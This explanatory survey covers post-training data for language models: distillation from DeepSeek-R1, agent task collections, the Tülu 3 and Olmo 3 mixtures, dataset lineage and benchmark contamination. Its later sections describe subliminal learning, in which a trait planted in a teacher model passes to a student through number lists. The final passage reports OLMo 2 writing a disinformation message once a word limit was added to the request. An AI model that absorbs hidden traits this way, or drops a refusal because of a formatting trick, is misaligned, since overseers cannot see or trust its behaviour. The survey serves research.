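Tülu 3 depended on chat data too, because its RLVR stage began from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When Ai2 skipped DPO, the model earned the same reward on the training problems but had to change more to reach it. Ai2 also found that a stronger starting model usually did better on the test.

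### R1's traces in other datasets

Users could see R1's full reasoning, so other developers could collect its traces and train smaller models to imitate them. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from existing datasets and had R1 answer them, even if the dataset already had answers. Their first large release had 114,000 examples, of which 89,000 were mathematics. R1's answers include the conversational reasoning style that DeepSeek's annotators had helped to create, so models trained on those answers are likely to pick up that style.

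For the third version, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter. In a typical experiment, they built 31,600 examples in a particular way, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and tested the model on mathematics, code and science.

The average score differed by 17 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Model-written questions could work as well as human-written ones. A set of model-written mathematics questions led to a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for NuminaMath's human-written questions. Using the two best sources of programming questions gave an average of 41.3, while spreading the same number of questions over 16 sources gave 36.4. This seems to contradict the results from instruction collections, where adding more tasks helped. The difference may be due to the tests,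 which all measure reasoning. Training on a narrow range of questions could still harm a model that has to handle whatever users ask.

The best teacher was not the strongest model. R1 beats QwQ-32B on several tests, by as much as 23 points, but students learned more from QwQ:

| Teacher | Average after training on programming questions | Average after training on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
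| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ's traces may have been easier for the student to learn from because the two models belong to the same family. Ma and colleagues tried and failed to use a larger teacher for on-policy distillation, which also suggests that a teacher has to suit its student.

Removing wrong answers brought no clear benefit. In mathematics, training on examples that had passed a check by a GPT model gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection of the same size. A long trace with a wrong final number may still contain many useful steps. Wrong marks do more harm in RLVR, where the mark is the only training signal.

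The finished dataset has 1.2 million examples, all with answers from QwQ. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it without reinforcement learning averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's own data.

### Agent tasks

A mathematics problem fits in a prompt, but a model that works as an agent also needs something to act on. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) divides an agent's task into four parts. For a software bug, the *world* is the program's code at a certain date and everything needed to run it. The *intent* is a user's report of the bug, and the *tools* include a command line and a compiler. The *grader* is a set of tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The world must be restorable to its starting point, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task.

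SWE-bench, a test for software agents, drew its tasks from *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Hall describes how few of them survived:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 Python projects | About 90,000 |
| Accepted, linked to a reported issue, and with a change to the tests | 11,407 |
| Also possible to rebuild and run | 2,294 |

Most of the early losses came from a missing intent or grader, and most of the later ones from an environment that no longer worked, for example because an old package version could not be rebuilt.

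OpenAI then hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 of the remaining tasks. They flagged more than two-thirds for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other serious faults. OpenAI released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken. Such faults make a benchmark less accurate. They would do more damage in training, because a model learns to avoid correct repairs that the grader rejects.

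Attempts at agent tasks also take a long time. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt was too slow. By 2026, developers were accepting that cost. Lambert reproduces figures from Microsoft AI for a million attempts on one day of a training run:

| Task | Median time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
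| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Research on the web | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

At that rate, a group of 16 attempts at a software task would take about 25 hours of running time in total, although the attempts can run at the same time. Lambert gives long attempts as one reason post-training now takes more than half of the leading laboratories' computing. Another reason is that models have to grade tasks that no program can check.

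### The missing commons

Hall argues that post-training has no equivalent of the web. Developers could pretrain language models because people had already published enormous amounts of text for other reasons. But a human task happens once, in circumstances that change as the person works, and usually nobody records the starting point or a way to judge the result. Software is the main exception, because programmers routinely save old versions, write tests and package programs with whatever they need to run. Even in software, some of the information was never written down, so Hall thinks building tasks is closer to manufacturing than to cleaning data.

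Several collections from 2026 test this argument. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) provides 32,079 software tasks, 14 times as many as SWE-bench, from 3,617 projects in 20 programming languages. Each task comes with a ready-made environment to run it in. The paper also provides more than 120,000 tasks with installation instructions instead of a ready-made environment. For these, software generated the problem statement from the pull request's description.

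Developers have started to reuse one another's tasks, as they did with chat datasets. *SWE-World* (2026) combines three earlier open collections with 16,600 new tasks. Its method does not use containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so it can include pull requests that other projects had to discard. *DockSmith* (2026) instead trains agents to build the containers, using about 200,000 pull requests. Laboratories also build tasks for their own models. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 software environments in nine languages.

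Software, then, now has a shared stock of tasks. Hall's explanation still fits well, because all of these projects had to rebuild worlds or write missing descriptions. How good the new tasks are is unclear. If they were faulty at the same rate as SWE-bench's, more than 21,000 of the 32,079 would fail a review like OpenAI's, though better automatic filters may have removed many of the bad ones.

Nearly all of these tasks involve programming. *GLM-5* describes a slide-making task in which software checks the layout, but most office work has no comparable grader. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (30 November 2026), Lambert still lists open-source reinforcement learning environments among the topics researchers have barely explored.

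## How the kinds of data are mixed, and what each one adds

A chat model usually learns from several of these kinds of data, and its developer must decide how much of each to use. Most companies keep the proportions secret. Ai2 publishes them along with the data, so anyone can examine what went into Tülu 3, released in November 2024, and Olmo 3, released a year later.

### The 939,344 examples in Tülu 3

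Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 examples before any preference training or RLVR.

| Kind of data | Components | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmarks and similar tasks | FLAN (89,982), tasks on scientific papers (10,000) and on tables (5,000) | 104,982 | 11% |
| Human-written answers | Aya (100,000), No Robots (9,500), OpenAssistant (7,132) | 116,632 | 12% |
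| User logs | WildChat, with GPT-4's replies | 100,000 | 11% |
| Public model-written maths and code | Evol CodeAlpaca (107,276), NuminaMath-TIR (64,312), OpenMathInstruct 2 (50,000) | 221,588 | 24% |
| Model-written tasks made for Tülu 3 | Maths (219,940), Python (34,999), instructions with checkable constraints (29,980) | 284,919 | 30% |
| Safety | WildJailbreak (50,000), WildGuardMix (50,000), CoCoNot (10,983) | 110,983 | 12% |
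| Questions about the model itself | Fixed answers | 240 | Under 1% |

Models wrote roughly three-quarters of the answers. Most of the human-written ones come from Aya, a collection that volunteers produced in 65 languages. No Robots and OpenAssistant, which are also human-written, together supply less than 2% of the mixture.

A model that is asked to write thousands of maths problems soon repeats itself, so Ai2 named a different imaginary person in each request, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a problem that this person might write. Ai2 made 43% of the prompts itself and took the rest from public sources. To set the proportions, it first looked for the best mixture for each skill, ignoring all other tests, and then combined the mixtures.

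### What Olmo 3 kept and dropped

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, has 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples. Fifteen of Tülu 3's 19 components reappear, most of them at nearly the same size, though WildChat tripled to 302,406 examples and the tasks on scientific papers shrank by half. Two more, the instructions that include constraints and the fixed answers about the model, were replaced with new versions. The remaining two, No Robots and NuminaMath-TIR, are gone. No Robots has a licence that forbids commercial use, and Ai2 filtered out such data, which is probably why it was dropped.

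Just over half of the mixture is new. It includes 310,572 reasoning tasks with checkable answers, 159,882 logic puzzles and 227,579 examples of using software tools. In most of the tool examples, a language model made up the whole exchange, including the user's request and the tool's output. About 29,000 record an AI agent using real search tools.

A component's name can stay the same while its text changes. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. For the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, it also used DeepSeek-R1 to replace the volunteers' answers in Aya and OpenAssistant, while keeping their questions. Ai2 then had to remove traces of the models that wrote the new answers, such as replies that named another developer or reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

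The table shows each subject's percentage share at each stage for the 32-billion-parameter Think model and for Instruct. "Pairs" are the comparisons used for DPO.

| Subject | Think, SFT | Think, pairs | Think, RL | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, pairs | Instruct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 42 | 20 | 29 | 17 | 24 | 37 |
| Code | 30 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Checkable constraints | 16 | 11 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
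| General conversation | 4 | 38 | 20 | 14 | 25 | 29 |
| Safety | 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Puzzles and tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| FLAN, Aya, tables and other | 5 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total examples | 2,253,916 | 200,000 | 104,869 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

The Think model's fine-tuning set is less varied than you might expect from its size. Its 752,997 maths examples from OpenThoughts cover only about 47,000 questions, because each question appears with 16 different solutions.

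User logs need a different kind of correction, for subjects that recur too often. Ai2 found that 1,284 of the 57,819 general prompts in a draft of the RL data mentioned Natsuki and 1,243 mentioned Monika, both characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. It then limited every character to at most ten prompts.

Several releases from 2026 also document their mixtures, though less completely. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes about 5.27 million fine-tuning examples. Of these, 51% are mathematics and code distilled from other models, and 53% include reasoning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses public fine-tuning datasets, many of them unchanged, and no new human annotation. The resulting model beats the developer's own chat version of the same base model on every reported test except creative writing. Nvidia's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) releases its fine-tuning and RL data,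 but only for olympiad mathematics.

### Twelve instruction sets on one base model

To find out what each of their twelve datasets adds, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each one separately, after cutting the largest to 100,000 examples, and ran the same tests on every model. The table gives some of the results. The last column is the share of each model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to davinci-003's.

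| Training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Questions in 11 languages | Code | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | **50.2** | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Human-written reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan 2022 | **50.6** | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
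| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca's prompts, GPT-4's answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | **36.6** | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | **70.5** |
| Four human-made sets | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| The same four and three GPT-written sets | 49.3 | **40.5** | **43.3** | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No dataset was best at everything. Training on Flan 2022 gave the highest knowledge score but the lowest win rate. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions reduced the model's score on hard reasoning problems to almost nothing, probably because the model learned to give short answers without working through the steps.

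The mixture of seven sets had the best average, 45.2, although it came first on only two of the six tests. ShareGPT alone averaged 42.0 and the four human-made sets 39.2, but ShareGPT's lead depends on the one test in which GPT-4 judged the answers. On the other five, the human-made sets averaged 40.1 and ShareGPT 36.3.

Student models could also be more cautious than their teachers. On a test designed to provoke hateful text, ChatGPT produced toxic output 27.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the model trained on ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to refuse anything remotely risky.

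*OpenDataArena* (2025) repeats this design on a much larger scale, with more than 120 datasets, 22 benchmarks and over 600 training runs. It uses the same training settings for every dataset, which makes the comparison fair in one way, but settings that suit a large dataset may not suit a small one. Developers nearly always train on mixtures, so they also need to know what a dataset adds to the others.

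### Removing and adding components

Lambert and colleagues tested what each kind of data adds by leaving out one group at a time from Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the average covers 12 tests.

| Left out | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | Competition maths (MATH) | Constraints (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
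| Nothing | 60.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Tasks written with personas | 58.6 | 62.4 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Maths data | 58.2 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Each group mostly affects the skill it was meant for. Removing the safety data, for example, lowers the safety score by 18 points and changes little else. But a removal test can make a dataset look less useful than it is. Leaving out the persona tasks removes about 220,000 maths problems but lowers the MATH score by only 1.4 points, presumably because the other maths sets cover much of the same material. The persona tasks with constraints have no substitute, and the IFEval score falls by 19 points without them.

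For Olmo 3, Ai2 started from 100,000 reasoning examples and, in each experiment, added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant together raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5 but lowered a code score from 35.4 to 28.7. Adding instructions with constraints, such as a request to write exactly three paragraphs, raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4. It also raised the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge of subjects such as law and biology, from 52.4 to 64.1. These instructions don't teach those subjects, so the model had probably become better at giving its answer in the form the test required. The experiments also changed the amount of training data, so part of any gain may come from that.

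Training on long reasoning traces can improve a model that is meant to give short answers. Ai2 fine-tuned an early Instruct model first on such traces and then on ordinary short answers. It averaged 47.8 over ten tests, compared with 44.5 for a model trained without the traces, and its answers were hardly any longer.

### Which comparisons work best

In 2024, Hamish Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of Washington compared 14 preference datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by training the same 13-billion-parameter chat model on each with DPO. Training on UltraFeedback, which scores each quality of a response separately, gave the best results, ahead of the datasets of human comparisons. Better data raised scores for instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

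They then repeated part of the comparison with PPO, which beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general subjects. A much larger reward model raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but made very little difference elsewhere. The data therefore mattered more than the algorithm, at least for a model of this size.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues again used DPO and found that using a larger number of distinct prompts improved the results. The choice of judge mattered much less. Results with GPT-4o and with the weakest of the other judges they tried differed by less than a point.

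By the time of Olmo 3, that way of making comparisons had stopped improving. Ai2 brought in a better judge and better models to write the answers, and got no gain over its older data:

| Preference data | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
| The data used for OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Better judge and better answer writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weak models among the writers | 56.3 |
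| The same, with the worst answer always the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Pairs from a large and a small model, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

Ai2's explanation is that nearly all the new answers were good, so the pairs contained little difference to learn from. The gain from combining the two kinds of pair comes mostly from one test, BBH, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. That rise accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the unjudged pairs.

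The subject of the prompts poorly predicted what the model would learn. Using more code prompts made the model worse at code. The right amount of data also varied by skill, because chat and logic scores stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition maths scores were still rising.

Later training can undo the gains from preference comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after supervised fine-tuning, 78.6 after DPO and 69.1 again after a long run of reinforcement learning. Over the same three stages, its score on unfamiliar constraints fell from 37.0 to 34.4, then rose to 68.1.

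### Are a thousand examples enough?

In May 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues, many of them at Meta, argued that mixtures of this size were unnecessary. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference training, and called the resulting model LIMA ("less is more for alignment"). Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* was that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

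Of LIMA's 1,000 carefully chosen training examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the advice site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the other 200 in a consistent style. On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than davinci-003's 65% of the time, and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

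Zhou and colleagues also trained smaller models on 2,000 to 32,000 Stack Exchange answers, and the quality of the replies stayed flat. This is weaker evidence that more data doesn't help than it seems, because all the extra examples came from one source and added no new kinds of task.

Another team, led by Bill Yuchen Lin, compared chat models with their base models token by token. For 78% of the tokens in Llama 2's chat replies, the base model would have ranked the same token first. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and warnings. Gudibande and colleagues similarly found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but not its knowledge.

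But these tests mostly measure whether people like an answer, which is where style matters most. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the human-written reasoning examples raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, from 14.5 to 40.0, but the win rate stayed at 6% because the model hadn't picked up a style that GPT-4 rated highly. Lambert and colleagues trained on increasing fractions of Tülu 3's mixture and found that the average score kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples, with especially large gains on GSM8K.

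*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper from the data company Scale AI, tested the claim on several families of models. Performance in maths, code and reasoning that combines several facts improved as a power law in the number of examples, so each doubling brought a predictable gain. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but left scores far below the best. The paper also reports that suitable fine-tuning made models better at absorbing new facts and using them to answer later questions.

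The evidence for LIMA's argument is strongest for stored knowledge. In the Tülu 3 removal tests, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.1 points whichever group of data was removed, while scores for maths and following constraints fell by 8 to 19 points. A mixture can therefore change a model's abilities with little effect on its stored knowledge. These tests don't rule out teaching facts through fine-tuning, because none of the groups was built to do that.

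In 2025, LIMO applied the idea to reasoning. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 carefully selected solutions, bringing it to 57% on AIME 2024. But the base model had already been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics.

### Base models that have already seen chat data

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the specialised midtraining mixture that Ai2 introduced with OLMo 2. For Olmo 3, Ai2 deliberately included post-training data in the midtraining mixture, so even the base model was trained on some. Of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, about 14 billion are model-written questions and answers, 6 billion are instructions from FLAN and Tülu 3, and 8 billion are reasoning traces, which together make up more than a quarter of the total.

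Some model-written data imitates older reading-comprehension datasets. Ai2 had Qwen2.5 write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, following rules modelled on the instructions that crowdworkers received for those earlier datasets. Training on the results improved scores on SQuAD, CoQA and DROP.

Ai2 compared two midtraining mixtures of equal size, one with the instructions and reasoning traces and one without. The model trained on the mixture with them scored higher on all six groups of tests for base models, averaging 50.7 against 48.8, with the largest gain in maths.

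When Ai2 put the Tülu 3 conversations into midtraining with their chat template, the base model began to print the template's special markers in its answers. The scoring software could no longer parse the answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46. Ai2 finally chose to separate the messages with blank lines and leave the template for fine-tuning.

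All this makes experiments on fine-tuning data harder to interpret. If a developer removes FLAN from the fine-tuning set of a model already trained on 5 billion tokens of it, the test measures only the effect of training on it again. A small fine-tuning set can also seem to produce abilities that came from midtraining. Reinforcement learning results are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to two early base models, the one with too few reasoning traces in midtraining never learned to go back and check its work, and its answers didn't get longer.

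### Closed models

Outsiders can't run removal tests on the mixtures of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but some findings probably hold for them in direction. OpenAI's judges preferred GPT-3 trained on plain demonstrations to GPT-3 trained on FLAN, which fits FLAN's very low win rate in Wang and colleagues' tests. InstructGPT also scored worse on reading tests as people came to like its answers more, a trade-off similar to the one between chat data and code in Olmo 3.

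The sizes of the effects are less likely to transfer to the leading closed models, which are probably far larger than the 7-to-13-billion-parameter models used in most of the experiments above. Wang and colleagues' mixture raised the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by 13.3 points, the 13-billion one by 7.0 and the 65-billion one by 0.5. It also lowered the 65-billion model's BBH score by 3.7 points.

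When Ai2 built Tülu 3, it could nearly always find a stronger model to write the training answers. A company with one of the strongest models has to rely more on its own specialist models, paid experts, checkable tasks and its users' conversations. The 11% share of user logs in Tülu 3's data is therefore a poor estimate of their share in the data for ChatGPT or Claude.

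## Tracing the ancestry of datasets and what is passed on

Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture has 19 components, many of which have components of their own. Li and colleagues traced its *data lineage*, the record of which earlier datasets it came from, back through eight generations. They also reconstructed the lineage of 82 other popular post-training datasets.

### Building the family tree

Dataset builders describe their sources in papers, code repositories, blog posts and README files, in no standard form. Li and colleagues had language-model agents read this material:

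1. An agent reads a dataset's page on Hugging Face and finds links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch and condense them.
2. Several agents list the datasets that went into it. For each source they record how the builders used it, how certain the link is and which passage supports it. They ignore datasets that the builders mention only as tests or for comparison.
3. Another agent merges the lists and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face addresses. It drops any source that is newer than the dataset it supposedly fed. People check the uncertain cases.
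4. Every remaining source joins the queue, and the process starts again from there.

Tracing the 83 starting datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. A dataset can belong to more than one subject.

| Subject | Datasets | Average depth, in generations | Share with no traced sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% |
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% |
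| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% |

General-purpose collections tend to combine many sources. P3 has 54 direct sources in the graph, and its multilingual successor xP3 has 79. Mathematics datasets are more often reworked versions of earlier ones. One line of descent runs from MATH and GSM8K through NuminaMath, OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData to Fast-Math-R1-SFT.

The averages somewhat exaggerate the contrast between general and mathematics data. If they count datasets with no traced sources as zero generations deep, the remaining datasets average about 3.3 generations for general data and 4.7 for mathematics. General data looks shallow largely because so many of its datasets have no traced sources.

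Li and colleagues also found that the number of new general-purpose datasets without earlier sources fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, which they interpreted as a sign of saturation. But part of the fall may come from their method. They chose their starting points by downloads, likes and citations, and new datasets have had less time to accumulate those or to acquire descendants.

The graph has larger gaps. The agents can't find a source that a dataset's builders left out or concealed. When a description says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents may record it as a direct copy. They also don't look for the sources of anything released before 2020, so PersonaChat, SQuAD and the other early corpora barely appear, although much of FLAN comes from datasets of that age. The graph links datasets only to other datasets, so a model that wrote the answers doesn't appear as an ancestor,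 even when it shaped the new data more than any earlier dataset did.

The same laboratory in Shanghai had added an interactive lineage explorer to *OpenDataArena* in December 2025, next to the test results for each dataset. Developers can see there what a dataset is made of and how a model trained on it performs.

### The same examples twice

A builder who combines two datasets may not know that one already contains the other. Fast-Math-R1-SFT includes OpenR1-Math-220k directly and again through Light-R1-SFTData, and 5.3% of its examples are redundant. Li and colleagues counted only exact copies, with the same instruction, input and output. By that measure, 17 of the 83 datasets had redundancy above 1%.

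The worst case was open-instruct-v1, at 46.48%. Li and colleagues attribute this to Self-Instruct, which open-instruct-v1 includes directly and also inherits through Alpaca. That explanation seems incomplete, because Davinci-003 wrote new instructions and answers for Alpaca, so few of them should be exact copies of Self-Instruct's examples. The duplicates may come from repetition within the Self-Instruct files or from an undocumented source. The graph shows which datasets descend from others, but identifying what was passed on requires comparing their text.

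Exact matching also misses the most common kind of reuse, in which a builder keeps the prompts and has a newer model answer them. To avoid collecting the same prompts repeatedly, Li and colleagues built a dataset only from roots of the graph, using 31 datasets with no traced sources. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 570,000 instructions. The resulting dataset's Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of instruction a set contains, was 452, compared with 438 for OpenHermes 2.5 and 133 for the much larger OpenThoughts3.

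A higher score means more variety, but not necessarily better training data. For OpenThoughts3, taking programming questions from a few good sources gave better results than taking them from many.

### How test questions reach training data

Datasets also pass on *contamination*, the presence of test questions in training data. Caco-1.3M, a large mathematics dataset, doesn't list the olympiad benchmark Omni-MATH as a source. It nevertheless contains 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 problems, or 37.95%, which it inherited from two parents:

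```
Omni-MATH: 4,406 problems
 |
 |--> DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset: 3,502 (79.48%) --|
 |                                                 |--> Caco-1.3M: 1,672 (37.95%)
 |--> Big-Math-RL-Verified: 2,554 (57.97%) --------|
```

The percentages are shares of the benchmark. If each copied problem appears once, the copied problems make up only about 0.1% of Caco-1.3M, so someone reading a random sample would probably miss them. They could still raise a model's Omni-MATH score, because the model would have been trained on more than a third of the test.

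Li and colleagues found contamination from five benchmarks in 19 datasets:

| Dataset | Benchmark | Test questions included |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA | 811 of 817 |
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | Omni-MATH | 4,265 of 4,406 |
| DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset | LiveCodeBench | 89 of 101 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | SciBench | 456 of 690 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | TheoremQA | 498 of 799 |

These counts again cover only exact matches, so they miss any question that a model rephrased. But descent from a benchmark doesn't prove contamination. The small reasoning set LIMO also descends from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR, but its builders may not have selected any of the test problems.

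Contamination can distort comparisons between datasets as well as between models. OpenDataArena ranks datasets using benchmarks that include Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, so a dataset that contains questions from them could rank higher even if training on it doesn't improve a model's general ability.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can search for copied text, but a student model can also inherit a trait from a teacher model's text that never mentions that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, they give a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt stating that it loves a certain animal. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and software discards any answer that contains anything else. They then train the student, a copy of the original model without the prompt, on the remaining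 answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues explained why this can happen when the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. In a simplified version of the argument, the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and fine-tuning has given the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. One training step on the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap of this change with the teacher's own change is

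$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different parameters, their outputs differ for many other reasons, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters, but its effect is similarly simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that it mostly shifts the model's internal activations in one direction:

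$$v = E_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $x$ runs over the requests for numbers. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Training on the original numbers gave the student a similar direction, and undoing the student's change along it removed more than half of the acquired preference. Traits that the direction couldn't produce in the original model, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, didn't transfer.

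### When subliminal learning works

The effect is fragile in the usual set-up. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied its dependence on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a parameter matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to add to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The table shows how often a Qwen model named the wolf after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, it named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

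| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The preference was strong only when the test used the same system prompt as training. It weakened at very high ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters.

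Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that neither LoRA nor a shared starting point is strictly necessary for transfer. They got transfer with full fine-tuning on small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

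| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually slight, and the median here leaves out all the failures. Transfer may be stronger with text that covers many subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have passed traits between different models by using a broad set of questions instead of numbers.

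Part of the effect comes from how often the biased teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing every number in a neutral model's lists with one drawn at random, matching only the biased teacher's frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In larger OLMo models they kept 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more there.

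Developers are most likely to meet these conditions when they train a model on the output of a closely related model, as DeepSeek did for R1 and Xiaomi did with its specialist teachers. Filtering the text would not reliably stop a trait from passing between such models.

Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation transferred preferences more consistently than number lists did. This is partly because a teacher model that prefers bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where the student wrote something else, and the student learns from that probability. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal words out of the loss, the transfer shrank sharply but didn't vanish.

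Inherited traits may be detectable without the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the research beyond language-only models, identifies such traits from the changes LoRA made to the student's parameters. In all of these experiments, though, researchers planted the trait deliberately, so the results are little evidence of how often ordinary distillation passes traits on.

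### From unwanted behaviour to single examples

Preference data can teach a model things its builders never intended. If the data is public, researchers can look for the examples responsible, as the interpretability company Goodfire has done with Ai2's models. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from a fault in OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied when the request also set a 50-word limit. Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had the same effect.

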